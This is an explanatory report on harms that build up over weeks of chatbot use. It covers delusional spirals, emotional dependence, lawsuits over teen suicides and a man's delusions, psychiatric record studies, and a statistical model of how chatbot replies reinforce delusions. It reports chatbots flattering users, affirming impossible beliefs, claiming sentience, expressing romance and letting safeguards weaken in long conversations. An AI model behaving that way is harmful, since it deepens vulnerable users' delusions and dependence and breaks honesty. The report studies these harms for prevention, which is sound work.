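# Foreseeing Harms That Emerge Only Over Long Use of AI Chatbots

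## What are harms from long use, and what does it mean to foresee them?

AI chatbots are programs that answer a person's messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Some harm from chatbots comes from a single bad reply, such as one that gives a wrong dose of medicine or instructions for self-harm. Other harm is longitudinal, meaning it appears or becomes marked only over weeks or months of use. Examples include delusions that grow over a long exchange, gradual withdrawal from other people, and emotional dependence, which is relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that its absence causes distress or other relationships suffer. Researchers want to know whether developers can predict longitudinal harm, and courts have begun to ask whether developers should have predicted it.

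An invented case shows why these harms are hard to foresee. Ruth, a bookkeeper, loses her job and starts using a chatbot to rewrite her CV. The replies are good and she keeps using it. In week two she describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot says her frustration makes sense. In week three she writes at one in the morning because she can't sleep, and it suggests a breathing exercise and says she can keep talking if it helps. When she mentions cancelling dinner with two friends, it says that rest is a reasonable choice. By week five she plans to sell bookkeeping templates online. The chatbot lists the plan's strengths, notes a risk or two and offers to draft a budget. By the end of week six, Ruth is sleeping five hours a night, hasn't seen a friend for a month, and has put most of her savings into the templates without asking anyone else's opinion.

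A reviewer who read only one of those replies would probably pass it. Clinicians describe real cases like this. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, writes that users can deteriorate in clinically meaningful ways without any overtly unsafe text, as they use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep, withdraw from people and narrow their attention to the chatbot. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes outputs that were each "locally appropriate", while the sequence changed users' beliefs, attachments and ability to act for themselves.

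### Basic terms

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it, as in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026). A session is one uninterrupted period of conversation. Ruth's six weeks might include sixty sessions and a thousand turns. Context is the earlier text the model reads before it writes its next reply, and it grows with every turn. Memory is a product feature that carries information about the user from one session to the next. With memory switched on, the chatbot in week five can draw on the lost job and the quarrel. Otherwise, Ruth has to explain them again in each session if she wants the chatbot to take them into account.

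Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the typical output as flattering or agreeable text that seems better to the person judging it but isn't.

A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is a product whose main purpose is company, friendship or romance. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companion chatbots from therapy chatbots such as Woebot and from general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, the kind that Ruth uses. General-purpose chatbots can cause harm too. Chandra and colleagues collected 290 accounts of bad psychological experiences with chatbots, and 70.3% of them involved ChatGPT, though that share partly reflects how many people use it.

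### How developers train and test a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how chatbots are usually trained. The developer takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Because each score applies to a response, this procedure does not directly reward or penalise how the user is doing a month later. Testing before release, as OpenAI described it in spring 2025, had a similar focus. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions, talked with it themselves, and checked its safety, mostly against malicious users but also on topics such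 as suicide. They then gave it to a small number of users and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o went through all of this and was still markedly sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Ruth would have given a thumbs-up to most of the replies she got. OpenAI believes this signal helped weaken the main one, which had held sycophancy in check. Trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy, and the company launched the update. It began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after the rollout was complete. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes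 over time.

### Weakening safeguards, changing users and harmful patterns

Talk of chatbots "going wrong over time" tends to run together three things that call for different tests.

Safeguards can weaken within one long conversation. The same message may get a careful reply at turn 2 and a careless one at turn 200, because the context has changed what the model is likely to write. Morrin recounts that Microsoft found its Bing chatbot more likely to stray from its intended tone in long conversations and temporarily capped session length in 2023, and that OpenAI has said its safeguards become less reliable as conversations get longer. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test using conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as earlier messages accumulated, while the October version stayed more stable. This kind of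 fault is visible in the text, so anyone who saw the late reply could mark it as wrong, and an engineer can compare versions.

The user can also change while the model's behavior stays the same. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who mentions signs of mental health trouble ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but may point to a higher-risk pattern if it happens across ten weekly sessions. The amount of text is about the same in both cases. Only the elapsed time differs, and language models track that badly. People's aims also shift over months, so a reply that suited Ruth when she wanted a CV may not suit her when she wants someone to talk to at night.

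Harm can also come from a pattern of replies in which no single reply is at fault. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, use the term "interaction harms" for problems such as unhealthy attachment, manipulation and overreliance, which develop through repeated interaction rather than through isolated outputs. They distinguish two kinds of model behaviour that lead to these harms. Compositional behaviour consists of replies that each look benign but have a worrying effect when repeated. Emergent behaviour appears only after several turns, which makes it similar to the weakening of safeguards. Ruth's case is compositional, because one sympathetic reply about her sister is ordinary kindness, but forty of them without a question about the sister's side steadily encourage Ruth to stay away.

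*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a large test of nine widely used chatbots in conversation with simulated users, which were language models instructed to play a person with a given history, vulnerability and aim. Risk typically built up over several turns and seldom came from a single catastrophic reply. The conversations ran to ten turns at most, so they are good evidence that risk accumulates within a sitting but only suggestive about what happens over six weeks.

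An investigator can find weakening safeguards in transcripts, but needs information about the person to detect changes in the user or the combined effect of many harmless replies. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a rater can classify a reply as friendly or empathetic and still not know whether it fostered dependence in the person who read it. All three harms can occur in one case. A single long record may include a reply that should never have appeared, a user who has changed since signing up, and hundreds of individually harmless sentences that pushed the user in one direction.

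### Four classes of harm

Mitchell and colleagues at Google, Cornell and Stanford classify longitudinal effects as socio-affective, cognitive, epistemic or clinical. They count an effect as longitudinal if it appears only with extended use or becomes more pronounced with it, so some of these effects may already be faintly visible in a short conversation.

Socio-affective harm concerns attachment and social habits. For example, a user talks to a chatbot every evening, comes to think of it as a partner, and lets friendships lapse. The bond strengthens as the chatbot recalls past conversations and gives more personal replies.

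Cognitive harm is the loss of skill or of sound judgement about when to rely on the machine. For example, an analyst who has a chatbot draft every argument for a year might then struggle to write one unaided. No single session would show the loss, because it comes from the analyst's lack of practice over the year. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that linked the use of satellite navigation to a decline in people's sense of route and place.

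Epistemic harms damage a person's beliefs and values. The best-known form is the delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. For example, a man wonders whether he has found a hidden code in public documents, the chatbot treats the idea as promising, he returns with more "evidence", and within weeks he is certain. The same model might have responded sensibly to the same idea in a brief exchange. Mitchell and colleagues also list slower epistemic harms, such as drift in a person's political views or goals, and persuasion spread so thinly across sessions that checking any single session would not reveal it.

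Clinical harm covers mental illness that begins or worsens during use, and use that the person can no longer control. Examples are a student with depression who speaks of hopelessness a little more often each week, and someone who spends more and more time with the chatbot despite trying to cut down.

The classes overlap. Ruth's lapsed friendships are a socio-affective harm, her unchecked trust in the business advice is a cognitive one, and her nights may become a clinical one. The scheme also centres on the user, while *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) includes people who never used the system, such as Ruth's sister, who loses part of a relationship. The paper also argues that long-term harm differs in kind from harm over a few turns, because it can alter a person's emotional judgement without her noticing. If so, asking users how they are doing will miss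 some of this harm.

### Kind, mechanism, rate and victim

Someone who asks whether the developer could have foreseen, in Ruth's first week, what was coming could mean at least four things. They could be asking about the kind of harm (do people come to depend on these products at all?), its mechanism (what in the replies, the memory or the user causes it?), its rate (how many users in a million does it affect?) or its victim (will it be Ruth?). A developer may be able to answer one of these questions well but not the others.

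Picano and Niyato offer a model that makes the difference exact. They place a user's relationship with a chatbot at one of five stages:

- instrumental use
- attributing thoughts and feelings to the system
- adapting one's own behaviour to its perceived social role
- emotional attachment that extends into daily life
- displacement of human relationships

After each turn, the relationship moves to a new stage or stays where it is with probability *P*(*z′* | *z*, *a*, *x*), where *z* is the present stage, *z′* the next one, *a* the type of reply (such as one that reinforces companionship or one that keeps a boundary), and *x* the user's profile. Predicting the kind of harm means saying which stages are harmful. The mechanism is how a type of reply changes the odds of moving up or down. The rate is the share of all users who reach a harmful stage within a given number of turns, and predicting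 the victim means knowing how *x* changes the odds for one person. Picano and Niyato tested their method in simulation and say that it still needs validation on data from real long-term use. The form of the expression is plausible, but nobody has yet estimated its values for real people.

The kind of harm is the easiest to foresee. Mitchell and colleagues have already listed kinds of harm, and older technologies supplied precedents, such as recommender systems that optimize for immediate engagement and foster addictive use. The mechanism is harder to foresee because events outside the chat also affect users. Ruth, for example, had just lost her job, which can by itself make a person sleep worse and see less of other people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for studies that follow people over time, with suitable comparison groups, to separate the effects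 of chatbots from those of users' circumstances.

There is less evidence about how common these harms are than the number of reported cases suggests. In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, the effects lasted a few weeks in 27.6% of the accounts and a year or more in 7.6%. But the researchers recruited only people who had lived experience of mental health problems and had already had a bad experience with a chatbot. Their results describe the kinds of harm in detail but don't measure how many users suffer them. This gap matters because even a rare harm can affect many people on a large service. A harm that affects one user in a hundred thousand would reach a thousand people on a service with a hundred million users. A developer who knew that rate could be nearly certain that some users would be harmed without knowing which ones.

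Predicting which users will be harmed may be the hardest part of all. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) records negative emotions 37 times and dependency 19 times among relational harms, but finds that each pairing of reliance and harm was unique to the participant, their circumstances and their relationship with the AI companion. Transcripts are of limited help because, as Morrin notes, two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

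These are all matters of factual foreseeability, meaning whether the evidence available at a given time allowed someone to predict the kind, mechanism or rate of a harm. Legal foreseeability is a judgement about whether a reasonable developer should have anticipated the kind of harm. Courts use it in deciding whether the developer owed a duty, breached it and is liable for the result. A court may find that a company should have expected a kind of harm even if the company could not predict which users would suffer it, or how many. A harm can also be factually but not legally foreseeable, if a researcher identified the risk so recently or obscurely that a court would not expect a reasonable developer to know of it.

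What counts as a harm from long use, and what it means to foresee one, depend on the date. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than even a year earlier, when such use had not been a primary focus. A year later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced safety updates meant to detect subtle or changing cues that a user's risk is growing over time.

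## What do reported incidents and usage figures show?

Most public evidence of harm that emerges over long use comes from lawsuits, news reports and psychiatric records. OpenAI has also published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The lawsuits contain the most detail, because plaintiffs can draw on long chat histories, but their lawyers choose quotations that help win the case.

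### Individual cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish, according to the *First Amended Complaint* that Edelson PC wrote for his parents' suit against OpenAI. In October he used it to study the state's driving rules. The complaint alleges that when he told ChatGPT late that autumn that he felt lonely and had no happiness, it explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings but did not suggest seeing a professional. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that Raine allegedly told it about suicidal thoughts in December. By March, according to the complaint, he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

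The family's lawyers also quantified the change in their summary of the case, *News Alert* (2025), which alleges the growth shown here. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Month in 2025 | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language | Implied number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | a few dozen | 1.6% | one or fewer |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 |

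The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm in December and more than twenty a week by April. The earlier figure of fifty-one a day would be over 350 a week, so the two measures must count different things. Both rise steeply, but anyone who wanted to set an alert based on such a measure would first have to decide what to count.

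The lawyers link the rise to 12 February 2025, when OpenAI changed its written guidelines for the model's behaviour and, they allege, weakened its protections on suicide. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, notes that the new guidelines left self-harm off a list of disallowed content but still barred the model from encouraging or enabling it. The timing alone is weak evidence that the change caused the rise, because Raine had been talking about suicide since at least December and his use might have grown that spring under the old guidelines too.

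OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the original complaint quoted selective portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

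These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A boy who has had suicidal thoughts for years can still get worse because of months of conversation with a chatbot, and the chatbot can recommend help a hundred times over thousands of messages. Neither side can observe how the boy would have fared without ChatGPT.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used the companion chatbot service Character.AI, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Her lawsuit alleges, in Arshad's account, that the chatbot told him to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts and did not direct him to a helpline. Character.AI argued in its defence that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. That argument would apply whether or not Garcia's version of events is right. A reviewer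 who saw the alleged reply alongside the message before it could have marked it as dangerous, so the case involves a single bad reply as well as a relationship with a companion product.

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from outside Toronto, was 47 and had no history of mental illness. The Logic reports that he had used ChatGPT since soon after its launch in November 2022, often for recipes and film recommendations. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) begins his story on 6 May 2025. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* puts the conversations at 300 hours over 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. According to Futurism, when he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, ChatGPT replied "Not even remotely crazy".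 He then sent warnings to everybody he could find.

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. According to CP24 (2025), his complaint claims that OpenAI's own tools flagged 83% of the more than 200 messages ChatGPT sent in one conversation for "over-validation", and that more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement". If so, the harm came from a pattern repeated in most of the replies. But nobody can tell how unusual these rates are without the same measurement on ordinary conversations, such as one about planning a birthday dinner.

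An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 28 April, eight days before Milton's story begins. If sycophancy drove the spiral, withdrawing that update did not remove enough sycophancy to prevent it.

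Psychiatrists Munkholm and Østergaard (2026) have since described a similar clinical case in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually moved on to deeply personal matters. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. Within eight weeks he had a severe manic episode and believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that his ability to predict the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. According to the psychiatrists, ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and then entered a psychiatric ward. His symptoms gradually resolved after discharge, and seven months later he had none and was working full time.

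This report is better evidence than a lawsuit because doctors examined the patient and found no physical illness or drug use, but the cause is still uncertain. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, with or without chatbot use, and mania makes people sleep less, talk more and pursue grand projects. The eight weeks of intense use could have helped bring on the illness, or could partly have been an early symptom of it.

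### Incident databases and collected testimony

Databases collect cases like these from published reports. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, lists Raine's death as Incident 1192 and links seven reports to it. One is Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), a commentary that takes its account of the conversations from the family's complaint. Seven reports like this may draw on only one or two independent sources. A case that no journalist, lawyer or relative makes public is unlikely to be listed.

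The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with the same limitation. It includes an entry on Brooks, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). But OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) is an entry for a research paper, a Danish review of patient records. Because an entry can cover one person or a study of many patients, a rising total is a poor measure of how many people came to harm. The entry on the Danish study also states that chatbot use "directly led" to worsening conditions, although the researchers say they did not show a direct causal link.

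The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects testimony from people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or a relative. By March 2026 it had stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations, according to a report in *The Guardian* that David Stephen quotes. Some contributors also submit their chat logs, as Tech Policy Press explains, and researchers have used such logs to study 19 users message by message. Researchers can learn from this material what a delusional spiral looks like, but they can't use it to calculate how often one occurs, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations, harmful or not, and never contacted the project.

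### Psychiatric records

Hospital records avoid some of this self-selection, because clinicians write them for other purposes. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their symptoms or ease loneliness.

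Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, but this figure does not measure the risk to a psychiatric patient, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search could find a case only if the subject came up and someone wrote it down. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He expects that far more cases went undetected. The count may also include patients who would have deteriorated anyway.

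A newer American review, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, looked only at patients with psychosis. It searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters classified 28 of them as cases of "AI psychosis". Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. A keyword search of medical records can therefore pick up patients who have delusions about ChatGPT but have never used it.

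Of the 28 patients rated as having AI psychosis, 60.7% were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than among the other patients. A developer screening users for a known diagnosis would have missed many of the 28. The raters most often judged that the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas (64.3% of cases). Most cases dated from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing is consistent with the view that sycophancy contributed, and also with the simpler explanation that more people were using chatbots by then and more clinicians were writing about them.

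Single case reports show how hard it can be to separate a chatbot's role from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a racing heart and a week of total insomnia, and her doctors investigated extensively for physical illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. "AI-associated psychosis" is a description rather than an established diagnosis (*The Parallel Consultation*), so different teams may be counting different things under that name.

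### Company estimates

Only the companies can look across all their users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three groups, as shares of the people active in a given week:

- 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania
- 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
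- 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

Raicu notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Of those, 0.07% is 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder did the same calculation and got 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

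Each estimate depends on a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories, and classifiers do badly with rare events. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Two hypothetical cases show how much such errors can matter. Suppose 160,000 of the 800 million users have signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It will flag 144,000 people correctly and about 400,000 incorrectly. The total is 0.07% of users, and nearly three-quarters of those flagged are false positives. Now suppose 1.12 million users have such signs, and a more cautious classifier catches half of them and never flags anyone wrongly. It also flags 0.07% of users. The number of affected users differs sevenfold between the two cases, yet both produce the same published figure, and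 OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates that would help readers tell which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness during a week, whenever those signs began, so even a perfect classifier would not give an incidence rate, which is the number of new cases in a defined group over a defined period. A man who is manic for eight weeks could appear in eight weekly counts, and the figure does not separate people who fell ill while using ChatGPT from people who were already ill when they opened an account. The match with the 0.07% in the Danish records is a coincidence, since the Danish figure covers almost three years and depends on what clinicians happened to write down.

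In a more recent study, Anthropic and the University of Toronto analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude and reported rare cases of what they call "reality distortion", as Stephen recounts. Severe "disempowerment", the study's broader term for a chatbot undermining a person's own judgement, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, according to BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?*. This share cannot be compared with OpenAI's because it counts conversations rather than users. One person may have hundreds of conversations, so a small share of conversations could involve a larger share of users, or a few users repeatedly.

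### Baselines, causes and warning signs

To estimate how much harm chatbots cause, researchers would have to know how often the same harm occurs among similar people who don't use them. For example, *News Alert* reports an estimate by Altman that 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide before ending their lives. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. If a tenth of the world's population used a product that had no effect on anyone, about 1,400 of its users would still die by suicide each week. Altman's estimate is therefore compatible with a chatbot that causes many deaths, prevents many, or does some of both. Still, a company with so many users should expect some of them to be in mortal danger every week.

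A few well-documented cases are enough to show that people with no known psychiatric history can develop severe delusions during weeks of chatbot use, while the chatbot agrees with them. A chat log can strengthen the evidence that the chatbot played a causal role if it shows that an idea appeared in the chatbot's replies before the user took it up. Drug regulators use voluntary reports of side effects in much the same way, to identify possible dangers and decide what to study, but they use other data to estimate how often the side effects occur.

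The cases also suggest warning signs. Raine, Brooks and the Danish student all began with everyday tasks. So did more than half of the nine people interviewed about their delusional spirals in research that Tech Policy Press describes. Use then grew to several hours a day or more, and for Raine it ran late into the night. Two of the three also moved from practical questions to intimate ones. The long hours and late nights fit the pattern that Morrin describes from clinical experience.

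Case collections can't show how well these signs predict harm, because they leave out people who showed the same signs and came to no harm. A student with a thesis due may also spend four hours a day with a chatbot, stay up until two and mention feeling lonely, then sleep normally again after handing it in. If there are a thousand such users for every one who becomes ill, an alarm based on hours and late nights would almost always be false.

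## How does harm build up over a long series of conversations?

Long hours and late nights are signs that something may be wrong, but they reveal little about how it went wrong. Chat logs are more useful because they preserve the order of the user's and the chatbot's messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, March 2026) reports findings from the logs of 19 users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, April 2026) uses nearly the same messages to estimate how strongly delusional messages from each side lead to more.

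### The logs of nineteen users

All 19 people said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in the press. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A conversation is one chat thread, which may cover several sessions because a user can leave it and return later. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Three users account for 57% of the messages, while five others supplied a single conversation each.

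Several of the histories begin as innocently as Ruth's. One person asked a chatbot for career advice, later talked with it mainly about spiritual life and romance, and began planning a wedding with a character it was playing. Another was writing a screenplay, grew attached to one of the characters, and had the chatbot play that character. A third was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation. This user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies.

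Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, each describing one thing a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express romantic interest or dismiss counterevidence. A language model read each message with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly that message matched each code. The researchers then counted the messages whose scores reached a cut-off.

The researchers checked the results on 560 messages, 20 for each code, with three people judging each message. The language model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.61 on a similar measure. The model therefore did almost as well as people do on a task that people find hard. Most of its mistakes were false positives. It wrongly flagged 116 messages that the majority thought did not match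 a code, and missed only 8 of the 191 that they thought did. Most of the counts are therefore probably too high, some by a lot. The majority confirmed 13 of the 14 messages flagged because the chatbot claimed sentience, but only 4 of the 13 flagged because it told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but this figure includes messages that restated what the user had just said (36.3% of chatbot messages), which a good listener also does. In 21.2% of messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious or had feelings, and this happened in 18 of the 19 logs. It is harder to find a harmless explanation for this second finding, which is also based on one of the more reliable codes. There is no matching count for ordinary conversations, which is also true of the "over-validation" figures in Allan Brooks's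 lawsuit.

### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined which messages were followed by longer conversations. For each code, they compared messages that matched it with non-matching messages at the same relative position in a conversation, and counted how many messages followed. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

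Affection and talk of an inner life may keep people writing, or long conversations may simply give romance time to develop. Either could produce much the same numbers. If nobody declares love before the hundredth message, a declaration halfway through a conversation is followed by at least a hundred or so messages, while the halfway point of a typical 14-message conversation is followed by seven. This gap would appear even if romance didn't affect anyone's wish to continue. Moore and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The logs also can't show whether people who kept writing still liked the conversations or only wanted more of them, but trials with real users can measure that difference.

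In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But romantic messages come in clusters. In the middle of a love scene, the chatbot's next message will probably be romantic whatever the user has just typed, because the chatbot's own earlier messages are also in the context. To separate the user's influence from the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages, researchers have to account for both at once.

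### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues built a model that does this for delusions. They labeled each message yes or no according to whether it earnestly endorsed a belief that is impossible or highly implausible. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages were delusional.

A delusional message can influence later messages in four ways. A chatbot's message can affect what the user writes next (the researchers call this belief reinforcement), and a user's message can affect what the chatbot writes next (belief mirroring). Each speaker's messages can also affect what that speaker writes later, which is called belief entrenchment in the user and self-consistency in the chatbot.

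The model keeps a running score for each path, which starts at zero in every conversation. Each delusional message adds an impulse of 1. The score then shrinks by a fixed proportion every time the speaker at the receiving end writes a message:

new score = *e*^(−*λ*) × (old score + new impulses)

The decay rate *λ* sets how quickly the influence fades. The half-life, which is the number of messages it takes for half of the influence to disappear, is ln 2 / *λ*. To predict whether a speaker's next message will be delusional, the model adds up three terms:

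log-odds = baseline + (coefficient × score from the other speaker) + (coefficient × score from the same speaker)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The coefficient sets how much a given score changes the log-odds.

The table shows the average estimates for the 19 users. The third column of figures is calculated from the first two and gives the push from one delusional message on the next message it can affect. The last column gives the average push along each path over all the logs, including repeated messages. These two columns are in log-odds.

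| Path | Coefficient | Half-life (messages) | Push on next message | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

In the model, users sway chatbots a little over twice as strongly as chatbots sway users on the next message. The coefficients differ by a factor of more than four, but the model applies the decay before an impulse has any effect, and the user's influence decays fastest. The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer, as Mehta and colleagues note, but its half-life is still less than one message. A single delusional reply therefore has almost no direct effect on what the user writes four or five messages later, so if this influence matters, it is because the chatbot keeps giving such replies.

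### A worked example

The strongest path on average is the chatbot's influence on itself. Suppose the user writes nothing delusional, so only this path matters. The chatbot's baseline log-odds are −2.57, or a 7% chance that a given reply is delusional. After one delusional reply, the score becomes *e*^(−0.27) × (0 + 1) = 0.76, the push is 1.25 × 0.76 = 0.95, and the log-odds rise to −1.62. The chance that the next reply is delusional is now 17%. If that reply is also delusional, its effect adds to what remains of the first.

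| Delusional replies in a row | Score | Log-odds | Chance that the next is delusional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.57 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.76 | −1.62 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.39 | 0.42 | 60% |
| 10 | 3.01 | 1.19 | 77% |

The chance of a delusional reply levels off at about 81%, because at that point each new impulse only replaces what has decayed. Recovery is possible but unlikely to be quick. After ten delusional replies, the chatbot would have to give five sensible ones in a row to bring the chance back down to 17%, and the probability of that is only about 3%.

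A delusional message from the user has a larger immediate effect than a delusional reply from the chatbot, but the effect fades faster. It raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from 7% to 21%. If nothing else delusional follows, the chance falls to 9% one reply later, compared with 14% at the same point after a delusional reply from the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user, who can set one off, has started it.

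This is plausible because a language model reads its own earlier replies as part of the context. If it has already confirmed a discovery four times, a fifth confirmation is a natural continuation. A chatbot that never flattered anyone could still keep a delusion going by staying consistent with what it had already written, which complicates the usual explanation that sycophancy is to blame. In the logs, the chatbot's own earlier messages had raised the odds of delusion more than sevenfold for about a quarter of its messages, while the user's earlier messages had done so for 3.2%.

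Some of this momentum may come from the method. The language model that labelled each message also saw the three messages before it, so a delusional message could have influenced the label of the one that followed. Conversations also tend to stay on one subject. If that subject is a faster-than-light engine, several replies in a row may count as delusional because of the subject, even if one delusional reply doesn't make another more likely.

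### Do the replies change the user?

The flywheel would matter little if users ignored it. To test this, Mehta and colleagues fitted a second, one-way model in which the chatbot echoes the user and itself but does not affect what the user writes. The two-way model fitted the data significantly better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 for three extra parameters, where anything above about 16 would be significant at the one-in-a-thousand level.

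The statistic is that large partly because the models were fit to some 181,000 user messages. The average improvement per message is small, with the two-way model giving only up to 1% more probability to what the user actually did. This is partly because most user messages aren't delusional, and either model predicts them easily.

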